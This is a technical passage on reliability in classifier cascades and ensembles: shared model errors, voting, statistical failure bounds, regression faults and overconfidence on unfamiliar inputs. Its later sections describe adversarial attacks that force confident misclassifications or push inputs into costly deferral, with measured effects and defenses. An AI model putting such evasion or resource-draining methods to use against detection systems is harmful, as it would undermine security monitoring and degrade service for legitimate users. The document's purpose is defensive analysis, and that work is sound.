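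*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how much a cascade depends on this ranking. The cascade passed inputs from GPT-5-nano to the more accurate Claude Opus 4.8, using agreement among five GPT-5-nano answers as its confidence score (AUROC 0.90). It was 12 percentage points more accurate than choosing between the models at random at the same cost. When Chen added noise to the score until its AUROC fell to 0.51, the advantage shrank to about 1 point.

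Inputs that every model gets wrong raise the cascade's minimum error rate further. Chen ran 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. No vote or cascade that outputs one of these models' answers could be right on more than 94.8% of the problems. The best single model was right on 83.6%.

The answer format also affects how often all the models fail together. On every one of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen asked 79 such questions without the answer options, all the models failed on the same 10. With options to choose from, some model in a large pool will probably guess correctly. This is also true of two-class problems, where a few random guesses would nearly always include the right answer. A low rate of shared failure among many two-class models is therefore weak evidence that a cascade could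 pick out the right answer.

Developers can measure how many errors the cascade cannot correct before they build the adjudicator. They run all the models on labeled test demands, count Model 0's confident errors, and add the passed-on demands that every later model gets wrong. If the total is too high, no choice of later thresholds will make the cascade accurate enough.

### Majority voting

A majority vote can overrule a confident error. Suppose three models estimate the probability that an attack session is benign as 0.97, 0.20 and 0.35. A cascade accepts the first model's 0.97 and misses the attack, but a majority vote labels the session an attack, two to one. Averaging the scores would still miss it, because the average is 0.507, just above 0.5.

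The vote runs all three models on every session, so 10,000 sessions require 30,000 model runs, compared with 11,300 for the cascade in the example. A vote can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the scores are 0.03, 0.60 and 0.70, Model 0 correctly classifies the session as an attack with high confidence, but the other two models outvote it.

A majority vote that includes weaker models can be less accurate than its best model alone, even when the models fail independently. If one model is wrong on 1% of inputs and two others are wrong on 10% each, at least two of the three are wrong on about 1.2%. In most of these cases, the two weaker models outvote the better one.

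A majority vote among equally good models can also do worse when the models have different weaknesses. Suppose that 3% of inputs are difficult and come in three equally common kinds. Model A always fails on kinds 1 and 2, B on kinds 2 and 3, and C on kinds 1 and 3. Each model fails on 2% of inputs, but two of the three are wrong on every difficult input, so the vote fails on 3%. Three copies of A would fail on only 2%. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note that such cases exist, but that if the versions are equally reliable on average, diversity always helps a system that fails only when all its versions fail.

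In practice, a majority vote among trained models is often less accurate than the best model in the group. Rosales and colleagues found this for most of the 364 possible groups of three from 14 image classifiers. Averaging the outputs worked better than voting. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from 15 language models. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on hard exam questions, and 2 points less accurate on an easier mixture.

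Chen combined models of similar accuracy. Groups of three different models were on average 2.7 points more accurate than three answers from the single best model, and they were more accurate in all 60 splits of the data.

The models in a TIGARS cascade would be poorly suited to voting. Models 1 and 2 were trained only on difficult sessions, so they could outvote Model 0 on easy sessions that it classified correctly. A developer who wants to combine models by vote should train each one on the full range of sessions.

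### Models that fail on different demands

Eckhardt and Lee's result, described earlier, applies to two models from the same development process, which share one difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to models from different processes. Let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the probabilities that models from processes A and B fail on demand x. If two teams build one model each without contact, the probability that both fail on a random demand X is

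P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X)] × E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X)).

The product would be the probability that both processes fail if their failures were independent. The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be difficult for both processes, and negative if demands that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose that there are two equally common kinds of demand, and that a model from process A fails on 20% of kind 1 and never on kind 2. The table shows three possible partners, each of which also fails on 10% of demands overall:

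| B fails on kind 1 | B fails on kind 2 | Both fail | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 2% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| 0% | 20% | 0% | −0.01 |

Two models from different processes can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, which is impossible when both models come from one process. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that an engineer could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They still expect using different processes to help, because the processes' difficulty functions will never be exactly the same.

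A negative covariance does not help if the second model fails often enough. If B fails on 30% of kind 1 and 70% of kind 2, the covariance is −0.02, but the two models fail together on 3% of demands, compared with only 2% for two models from process A.

Littlewood and colleagues advise choosing a method for the second version that is as reliable as the first on average, but strongest where the first is weak. They add that developers seldom know where each method is weak. A cascade may solve this problem, because Model 0's scores identify the inputs that are difficult for it, and Model 1 trains on those inputs.

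### Whether training on difficult cases helps

Littlewood and Miller's formula describes a system that fails only when both models fail. A cascade fails in more ways, because Model 1 can turn a demand that Model 0 would have answered correctly into an error. For one particular pair of models, let D be 1 if Model 0 passes a demand on and 0 if it doesn't, and let F be 1 if Model 1 is wrong about the demand and 0 if it is right. Model 1's contribution to the failure probability is then

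P(D = 1 and F = 1) = E[D] × E[F] + Cov(D, F).

Training Model 1 on difficult cases should lower this covariance, but that alone doesn't prove that it helps. In the next table, Model 0 passes on 1,000 of 10,000 sessions to one of three invented versions of Model 1:

| Version of Model 1 | Errors on the 1,000 it receives | Errors if run on the other 9,000 | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all sessions | 150 | 350 | 0.010 |
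| Successful specialist | 100 | 1,900 | −0.010 |
| Failed specialist | 150 | 1,850 | −0.005 |

The failed specialist has a lower covariance than the model trained on everything, but only because it has become worse at easy sessions. The cascade never sends it those sessions, so the cascade makes the same 150 errors as before.

There is little evidence that specialization reduces errors on the demands Model 1 receives. The ImageNet trial showed no such benefit, and Bloomfield and colleagues gave no figures for network traffic. To estimate the two difficulty functions, researchers would have to train the whole cascade many times from different random starting points and count the failures on each demand. No such study appears to have been published as of December 2026.

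Using different architectures may be a more dependable way to make models differ. Rosales and colleagues found that it increased the differences in the models' predictions, internal activity and the pixels they relied on, which were all three of the measures used. They also tried training models together, with either a penalty for similar predictions or a target that combined each model's accuracy with the group's. The combined target made the groups more resilient to damaged images.

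However, disagreement between models is not a good goal in itself. Among the 364 groups, those whose models disagreed more tended to gain less from being combined, probably because many of the disagreements came from weak models.

### Shared errors in recent models and programs

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that choosing models from different developers does less to prevent shared errors than one might hope. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* uses a version of the covariance formula for two particular models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors:

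P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When the researchers paired language models from different families instead of the same family, the average correlation for one type of probe fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

A small difference in accuracy can cancel out the benefit of a lower correlation between two models' errors. If two models are each wrong on 10% of inputs and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, both are wrong on 4.2% of inputs. Replacing one with a model from another family might lower ρ to 0.26, but if the new model is wrong on 15% of inputs, both are wrong on 4.3%.

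Models from different companies can make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

Language models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated probabilities for 568 questions about events, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data, but leaving those out barely changed the correlation between the models' errors.

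Correlations between pairs also don't determine how often three or more models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all demands, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter, as independence would predict. All three could fail together on a quarter of demands, with exactly one wrong on the rest, or they could never all fail together, with exactly two wrong on three quarters of demands and none wrong on the rest. For Chen's 67 models, a standard statistical model fitted to every pair predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of the mathematics problems, but they all failed on 5.2%.

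Programs written by language models also share failures, but combining programs from different sources can help a lot. Almeida and colleagues tested such programs in the paired arrangement described earlier. The table shows how much less often the pairs failed than single programs on the same arithmetic exercise, again for programs that failed on one demand in 10,000 on average.

| Pair | Reduction in failures |
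|---|---|
| Two human-written programs | 168 times |
| Two programs from language models | 3,345 times |
| One of each | 6,342 times |
| Independent failures, in theory | 10,000 times |

The gains were much smaller on a second exercise, in which programs had to determine whether one number divides the factorial of another. For programs that failed once in 100,000 demands, a pair with one human-written program and one from a language model failed 407 times less often than a single program. The factor was 212 for two human-written programs and 119 for two from language models. It would have been 100,000 if the programs had failed independently.

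On the first exercise, pairing a C++ program with a Java program, both written by language models, cut failures by a factor of 44,378 when single programs failed once in 20,000 demands. If the two programs had failed independently, the factor would have been 20,000, so the covariance between their failures was negative at that failure rate. Almeida and colleagues warn that results at failure rates this low can depend on a single remaining type of fault.

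Increasing the randomness of the language models' output made pairs of their programs fail together less often on two of the three exercises, but did not change how well their programs complemented human-written ones. Human-written programs therefore provided a kind of diversity that more variation among the models' programs did not. This is a reason to doubt that TIGARS makes Model 0 and Model 1 differ enough by changing only the training examples.

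### What testing can establish

Whatever the models have in common, developers can test how often the finished cascade fails. Suppose that it answers n independent demands without a failure. If its true failure probability were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n demands without failure, the 99% confidence upper bound on the probability of failure per demand is about 4.6/n. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a protection system needs about 4,600 demands without failure to show, with 99% confidence, that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. To show that it fails no more than once in 10,000, it needs 46,000. Engineers completed such a test for the software that helps shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor.

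If the cascade in the 10,000-session example had made no errors at all, the bounds would be:

| Answers from | Sessions without an error | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 9,000 | 0.033% |
| Model 1 | 700 | 0.43% |
| Model 2 | 300 | 1.0% |
| Whole cascade | 10,000 | 0.03% |

The test bounds Model 2's failure rate much less tightly than Model 0's. To lower Model 2's bound to 0.033%, developers would need 9,000 sessions that reach it, which means running about 300,000 through the cascade. The bound for the whole cascade still holds as long as only 3% of sessions reach Model 2. But if traffic changes and 30% reach it, the test can no longer rule out that Model 2 alone causes failures on 0.3% of all sessions, ten times the bound for the whole cascade.

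Real classifiers make errors, and the small sample still matters when they do. Model 0 made 45 errors in 9,000 answers, an error rate of 0.5% with an upper bound of 0.64%. Model 2 made 75 errors in 300 answers, a rate of 25% with an upper bound of about 30%.

The calculation assumes that the test demands are independent and come in the same mix as in use. But sessions recorded during one attack can be nearly identical. If 9,000 sessions came from 100 recordings, and the sessions within each recording were all alike, they would count as only about 100 independent demands, and the bound would be 3%.

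Developers testing the cascade need labels for a random sample of the sessions Model 0 accepts, as well as for uncertain sessions. Labeling only uncertain sessions saves money in training, but in testing it would miss all of Model 0's confident errors, which are among the accepted sessions. With 45 errors in 9,000 accepted sessions, developers would have to check 200 on average to find one.

### Conservative Bayesian assessment

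A developer may have reasons to trust a classifier before the test, such as good results from earlier versions. Bayesian statistics can take these into account, but it normally requires a full prior distribution, which gives the probability of every possible failure rate as judged before the test. Few people could justify one in detail. *Loss-size and Reliability Trade-offs Amongst Diverse Redundant Binary Classifiers* (Salako, 2020), a study from City, University of London, requires only one number from this distribution.

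That number, μ, is the probability that the assessor would have given in advance to the exact sequence of successes and failures in the test. Many prior distributions agree with the same μ. Salako proves which of them gives the worst result after k failures and r successes. The expected probability of failure on the next demand is then the larger solution u* of

u^k × (1 − u)^r = μ.

With no failures, this becomes u* = 1 − μ^(1/r). An assessor who thought Model 0 had a 5% chance of passing 9,000 tests gets 0.033%, the same figure as the 95% bound. An assessor who put the chance at 50% gets 0.008%. For Model 2 and its 300 tests, the figures are 1.0% and 0.23%.

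Salako also shows that the probability that the next n answers are all right is at least (1 − u*)ⁿ, which equals μ^(n/r) if the test had no failures. With μ at 50% and 300 successful tests, this lower bound is 50% for another 300 answers and 0.1% for another 3,000.

The method also works for classifiers that fail during the test. Suppose a model makes 3 errors in 300 answers and μ is one in 100 million, which is small because it refers to one exact sequence. The worst-case error probability for the next answer is then 2.4%, compared with the observed error rate of 1%. The smaller solution of the equation, about 0.3%, is the most optimistic result consistent with the same μ, so an assessor who arrives at a figure near it should be suspicious.

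The choice of μ is the method's weak point, and Salako does not settle how an assessor should justify it. The method also assumes that successive demands are independent and have the same probability of failure.

The study identifies another problem with comparing classifiers by failure probability alone. Suppose again that a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed attack a loss of 20, and that two classifiers have the same expected loss of 0.02 per session. If the first makes only false alarms and the second only misses attacks, the first is wrong on 2% of sessions and the second on 0.1%. The second is more reliable, but each of its failures is more harmful. Developers of a cascade should therefore check what kinds of errors make up its floor, because 45 missed attacks would be much worse than 45 false alarms.

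### Regression faults

All these assessments apply to a fixed set of models. Developers often retrain a network when they get more data, and this can introduce new errors even as it improves average accuracy. Bloomfield and colleagues called these errors *regression faults*, after the regression tests programmers use to check whether a fix has broken something else.

In the retraining experiment described earlier, accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but 784 of the 170,603 test sessions went from right to wrong. Total errors still fell by about 2,200, so retraining must have corrected about 3,000 old ones.

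Bloomfield and colleagues also found regression faults in ensembles, where they can undo the benefit of diversity. Suppose a vehicle measures distance with both a camera and a laser scanner, and the camera's network handles a situation in which the scanner fails. After retraining, the network might do better on average but fail in that situation too. The researchers didn't test this case, but their results don't rule it out.

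Retraining Model 0 also changes which sessions Model 1 receives, so it can harm a cascade in ways that Model 0's accuracy doesn't reflect. The table shows four invented attack sessions, with an uncertain band from 0.1 to 0.9. Model 1 classified the second and third sessions correctly before Model 0 was retrained.

| Old score | New score | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | Model 0 is right | Model 1 decides |
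| 0.40 | 0.04 | Model 1 is right | Model 0 is right |
| 0.60 | 0.93 | Model 1 is right | Model 0 is wrong |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | Model 0 is wrong | Model 1 decides |

The third session would not count among the 784 regression faults, because Model 0 alone predicted "clean" both times. But the cascade's answer changes from right to wrong, because the session no longer reaches Model 1. The first session now reaches Model 1, which was not trained on anything like it. The cascade can correct the fourth session for the first time.

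Retraining Model 0 also undermines earlier tests of Models 1 and 2. Their weights haven't changed, but their error rates were measured on the sessions that reached them before the retraining. Retraining Model 1 likewise undermines earlier tests of Model 2, but retraining only Model 2 doesn't affect the evidence about the other two. Littlewood and colleagues advise treating a changed program as new and counting only the failure-free operation since the change. In a cascade, a change to Model 0 therefore restarts the count for every model.

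Developers can reduce the work by running every model on every labeled test session and storing the scores. After retraining Model 0, they need to run only the new version, and can work out the cascade's new answers from its scores and the other models' stored scores. Comparing these with the old answers also shows which sessions went from right to wrong. But if developers keep retraining until this list looks acceptable, they have fitted the cascade to the test set and need new sessions before they can use the 3/n bound again.

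## Unfamiliar and hostile inputs

An *unexpected input* is one of a kind absent from the training data, such as a session from an attack that nobody had recorded before training. A cascade passes such a session to another model only if Model 0's confidence score is low. But neural networks often give unfamiliar inputs very high confidence scores, and an attacker can deliberately raise or lower a score.

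### Why confidence can be high far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this behaviour results from the structure of ReLU networks, a very common kind of network. Their units output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. A ReLU network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the raw output for every class is a linear function of the input, plus a constant.

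Multiplying all the features of any input x by a growing number α eventually moves it into one region, where it stays, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. There, the raw output for class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The gap between the leading class and every other class therefore grows linearly with α, and the top probability approaches 1. The exceptions are a negligible set of directions in which two classes tie, and regions where two classes have identical weights, which should hardly ever occur in a normally trained network.

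Suppose that in a two-class network the gap between the raw outputs is 0.5α. The top probability is then 0.62 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 4 and 0.99995 at α = 20, even if no training example lay beyond α = 2. Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem, because dividing the raw outputs by 2 only doubles the distance at which the network reaches a given confidence. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because the network's confidence is high on these distant inputs.

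Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. It applies more directly to network traffic, where a session's duration or number of bytes has no fixed maximum. Developers can cap each feature at the highest value in the training data, but this doesn't exclude unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values.

Networks can also be overconfident about images within the normal range. Hein and colleagues trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and measured its average top probability on other images. Equal probabilities for all ten classes would give 0.10.

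| Images | Ordinary training | Training with noise images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Noise chosen to produce high confidence | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The last column shows the researchers' remedy, which was to fill half of each training batch with noise images and train the network to give all classes the same probability on them. This did not reduce accuracy on the original task. It worked well on noise and house numbers but made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10. A new attack that resembles normal traffic is probably closer to the CIFAR-100 case.

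The remedy also did not remove the effect that the theorem describes. The CIFAR-10 network still reached 99.9% confidence on a typical noise input when the researchers multiplied the input by 45, compared with 8 without the remedy.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives the network an extra class that comes to dominate the original ones as an input moves away from the training data. The paper proves that confidence in the original classes then can't become arbitrarily high on far-away inputs. The method offers much less protection against unfamiliar inputs that lie close to familiar ones.

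Developers still commonly train classifiers on stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) lists noise, corrupted inputs, mixtures of classes and unrelated datasets as usual choices, and still treats overconfidence as an open problem. But developers have to choose the stand-ins before they know what inputs the classifier will receive.

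### An unfamiliar input in the cascade

If Model 0 gives a session from a new attack a score of 0.999, the cascade labels the session "clean" and runs no other model. This mistake adds to the floor of confident errors, but the developers' estimate of that floor won't include it because their test data contained no such attack.

Even when Model 0 is uncertain and passes a session on, Models 1 and 2 may still misclassify it, since they trained on parts of the same data. Suppose that each of the three models confidently labels 40% of sessions from a new attack "clean" and 20% "attack", and is uncertain about the other 40%, independently of the other models. The table compares Model 0 alone with the full cascade when both refer uncertain sessions to a person.

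| | Model 0 alone | Three-model cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "clean" | 40% | 62% |
| Answers "attack" | 20% | 31% |
| Refers to a person | 40% | 6% |

If the person recognizes every attack, Model 0 alone misses 40% of these sessions and the cascade misses 62%. Each extra model adds another chance of a confident wrong answer. The later models may justify this risk on familiar inputs by answering most of them correctly, but there is little reason to expect that on unfamiliar ones.

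### Testing ConfBoost on unexpected inputs

Zoppi and Popov tested how well their ensembles recognize kinds of attack and fault that were absent from the training data. For each dataset with more than one such category, they removed one category from the training set, trained the classifiers to separate normal examples from anomalies, and tested them on the full test set. They repeated this for every category. Going by the categories they list, 14 of the 23 datasets have more than one, which gives 73 reduced training sets.

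The measure is the share of examples from the missing category that a classifier labels as anomalous. The table gives the averages, using for each ensemble the better of two ways of combining its models' outputs. The last two rows are unsupervised detectors.

| Base estimator | Alone | ConfBag | ConfBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.426 | 0.512 | 0.667 |
| Random forest | 0.424 | 0.487 | 0.658 |
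| XGBoost | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.644 |
| Logistic regression | 0.253 | 0.288 | 0.514 |
| Isolation forest | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.451 |
| INNE | 0.457 | 0.469 | 0.508 |

ConfBoost raised the share substantially for all eight supervised classifiers. It made little difference to most of the five unsupervised detectors, whose scores changed by −0.01 to +0.05. Used alone, these detectors generally did better than the supervised classifiers, probably because they don't rely on examples of known attacks.

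This measure does not count false alarms. A program that labeled every session anomalous would score 1, and one that tossed a coin would score 0.5, higher than any of the 13 base estimators alone. If 100 of 10,000 sessions came from a new attack, replacing a decision tree with ConfBoost would catch about 24 more of them. If the false alarm rate on the other 9,900 also rose from 1% to 2%, the operator would get 99 more false alarms, about four for each extra attack session caught.

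Some indirect evidence suggests that false alarms did not rise excessively. In the main accuracy test, ConfBoost with decision trees had a higher Matthews correlation coefficient, which penalizes false alarms, than a single tree. But the settings that gave the best result in that test may not be the ones that produced the 0.667. A comparison at equal false alarm rates would settle the question.

Zoppi and Popov attribute the gain to using confidence in training, but they don't isolate the cause. Averaging many trees can't be the main reason, because a random forest already averages 100 trees and did no better than a single tree. Trying many settings probably doesn't explain the gain either, since ConfBag had three times as many settings as ConfBoost and gained much less.

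A more likely reason is the change in the training data. A classifier must also label regions where it has no examples, and when most of the data is normal, it tends to label much of those regions normal. ConfBoost makes confidently classified examples rarer in each new sample. If most of those examples are ordinary normal sessions, later models will label a smaller region as normal, and more unfamiliar sessions will fall outside it. Some unusual but harmless sessions will also fall outside it, so the missing false alarm figures are needed to judge the benefit. Researchers could test this explanation by training ordinary trees on samples with the same proportion of anomalies as those used for ConfBoost's later models.

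The gain probably doesn't carry over to a cascade. In ConfBoost, later models can outvote a first model that confidently labels a new attack normal, but in a cascade they never receive the session. Suppose Model 0 detects 43 of 100 sessions from a new attack, confidently accepts 50 as clean, and is uncertain about the remaining 7. Even perfect later models could raise the number detected only to 50. A fully grown decision tree used as Model 0 would pass on almost nothing, because nearly all its scores are 0 or 1.

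A developer could use a whole ConfBoost ensemble as Model 0, but an ensemble of 20 models would need at least 20 model runs for every session. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement.

Zoppi and Popov also warn against optimizing the confidence threshold automatically during training. The validation data would contain only familiar inputs, so a threshold fitted closely to it could make the ensemble worse on unexpected ones. Setting the limits of a cascade's uncertain band automatically carries the same risk.

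### Attacks on confidence and on computing cost

An attacker may try to cause a confident wrong answer that ends the cascade early. A malicious session gets past a TIGARS cascade if Model 0 confidently misclassifies it, whereas in a majority vote the other models could outvote Model 0. An attacker may instead make many inputs look uncertain, so that the system uses its computing capacity on later models and slows down for everyone.

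Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, measured both effects on 33 cascades of language models. In the worst cases, attacks lowered accuracy by 84.6%, increased token use by 148.9%, and made the cascade take 108.9% longer. A single attack could both reduce accuracy and increase token use. The researchers argue that the cascade design is part of the problem, because a query that stops at a weak early model never reaches a stronger one. Model 0 in a TIGARS cascade need not be weaker than the others, but inputs it classifies confidently also never reach them.

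Attacks can reduce accuracy even if they only affect which model is asked. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studied a system that assigns each CIFAR-100 image to its own classifier or one of three simulated experts. Attacks on the assignment cut accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%, although the classifier and the experts were as good as before. When the attack steered images to the weakest expert, accuracy fell to 13.4%.

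One defense trains the assignment rule to withstand small changes to the image. This raised accuracy under the general attack by 32.6 percentage points, to 49.8%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5.8 points, to 67.0%. The defense therefore raises overall accuracy only if attackers have altered more than about 15% of images. The loss was smaller on an object detection task, at only half a point on a 100-point scale.

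*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of an attack designed to increase computation. In the system it tests, a small model on a user's device classifies each image in 1.3 milliseconds and passes uncertain ones to a large shared model, which takes 27.4 milliseconds. Altering the images slightly raised the share passed on from 46.3% to 99.9% and reduced the large model's accuracy from 90.6% to 82.4%. The attack worked even though the small model's scores were well calibrated on ordinary images.

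The shared model could process about 36.5 images per second. It normally received 23, or 46% of the 50 requests arriving each second. If half of the requests came from an attacker and all of those were passed on, it would receive 0.5 × 23 + 0.5 × 50 = 36.5 per second, which is its full capacity. Queues grow quickly near this point, and in the researchers' simulation the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary requests became about ten times as long. The attacker sent no more requests than a normal user would, so limiting the number of requests would not have stopped the attack.

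Unfamiliar or hostile inputs can add less computation to a TIGARS cascade, because its three equal models never need more than three runs per session. That maximum is 2.7 times the average of 1.13 runs in the earlier example. An operator can provide enough processors for the worst case, but this gives up most of the savings.

Cleaning the inputs before classification, for example by compressing images, has had mixed results. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that one such method let networks that can stop partway through their layers answer early again on more than 85% of attacked images. But when attackers took the cleaning into account, all twelve methods tested against *GateDrain* failed, and at least 99.8% of images again went to the large model.

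Training on altered inputs was more effective for language models that can answer from an early layer. Attacks had raised the average stopping layer to 11.5, and the training brought it back to the normal level of about 6. The training also lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 8 to 18 percentage points.

### Checking whether an input is familiar

A separate check can measure how closely an input resembles the training data, for example by its distance from the nearest training examples. The cascade then accepts a confident answer only if the input passes the check. Inputs that fail should go to a person or trigger a safe default. Sending them to Model 1 makes little sense, because it was trained on a subset of Model 0's examples.

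Confidence is a poor check for unfamiliar inputs. In tests by Hein and colleagues, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs also accepted 78% of house-number images. Training with noise images lowered the acceptance rate for house numbers to 12%, but the rate for CIFAR-100 photographs only fell from 71.5% to 71.1%.

Many better checks exist, but none is best in every case. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 of them on 56 versions of ResNet50, the network that Rosales and colleagues used in their ImageNet cascades. The versions were all trained on ImageNet, but by different methods. Detection of unfamiliar images improved with the network's accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard version, and then declined slightly. Some of the training methods that raise accuracy also make the network's internal representations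 of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Checks based on distances or other statistics of these representations held up better than those based on the network's outputs.

Developers who replace Model 0 with a more accurate version should therefore retest the familiarity check. They should also test it separately on missed attacks, because distance from the training data hardly predicted these in the study by Pitsiorlas and colleagues.

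*Competence Measure Enhanced Ensemble Learning Voting Schemes* (McFadden, 2025) combines a familiarity check with voting. The method gives each model a competence score, which includes the probability that the input resembles the model's training data, and excludes models with low scores from the vote. In a test with two random forests that predicted diabetes from a health survey, this produced fewer false alarms and fewer missed cases than always using the more confident model.

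McFadden's system applies the check only when the models disagree, which happened on 5.7% of the test cases. This would not help a cascade, because no second model has run when Model 0 gives a confident answer. The test cases also came from the same survey as the training data, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

A check also produces false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs, it will flag about 450 of the 9,000 sessions that Model 0 answers in the earlier example. At two minutes each, an analyst would need 15 hours to review them, compared with ten hours for the 300 sessions that reach Model 2.

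### Auditing accepted answers

Some confident errors will pass any familiarity check, so operators also need to audit a random sample of accepted answers. An audit can reveal a new kind of attack and provide labeled examples for retraining, but it can't correct errors outside the sample. If 1% of the sessions that Model 0 accepts come from a new attack, a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% do, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000.

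A later model could do part of this work automatically. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) examines a similar mechanism as a privacy defense for networks that can stop at an early layer. When confidence is high enough to stop, the network does so only with probability p, which makes it harder to infer from the response time where it stopped. Lowering p strengthens the protection but slows the network.

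In the 10,000-session cascade, a p of 0.9 would send 900 of Model 0's 9,000 confident sessions to Model 1, nearly doubling the number it receives. Model 1 was trained only on difficult sessions, so its answers on these 900 should not replace Model 0's. The system could record disagreements for a person to examine, or use a separate auditing model trained on the full range of sessions. An auditor that makes the same mistakes as Model 0 would still miss some attacks, so people should also check some cases where the models agree.

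Operators can also monitor how often each model runs. *AESOP* (2026) notes that a sustained attack is harder to hide from a monitor that combines evidence from many inputs than from one that checks each input separately. If a cascade normally passes 10% of sessions to a further model and sessions are independent, it should pass about 100 of every 1,000, with a standard deviation of 9.5. A count of 150 would be a clear warning. Real sessions come in clusters, so the alarm threshold would have to be higher. Monitoring can detect a large increase in uncertain inputs, but it can't detect a single input that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

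### Limiting deferral

Limiting the number of inputs passed on limits how much extra computation an attack can cause, even if the system can't tell which inputs are hostile. The defense in *GateDrain* by Gu and colleagues gives each user a quota and reserves part of the large model's capacity for users who have proved their identity. When a request exceeds a limit, the user gets the small model's answer, which is already available.

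Individual quotas don't stop an attacker who uses many identities, so the researchers also tested a total limit for all unidentified users. According to the survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues, this limit cut the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the system then refused to pass on 52.1% of legitimate requests from unidentified users, up from 2.8%, and estimated accuracy for all ordinary users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

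A limit would similarly reduce accuracy in a TIGARS cascade. In the 10,000-session example, Model 0 is wrong on 25% of the sessions it passes on, while the later models are wrong on 11% of them, so every 100 sessions the limit holds back would add about 14 errors. An attacker could also use up the limit with harmless sessions so that a real attack gets only Model 0's uncertain answer. Treating uncertain sessions above the limit as suspicious would be safer for a network monitor, although it would produce many false alarms during an attack.
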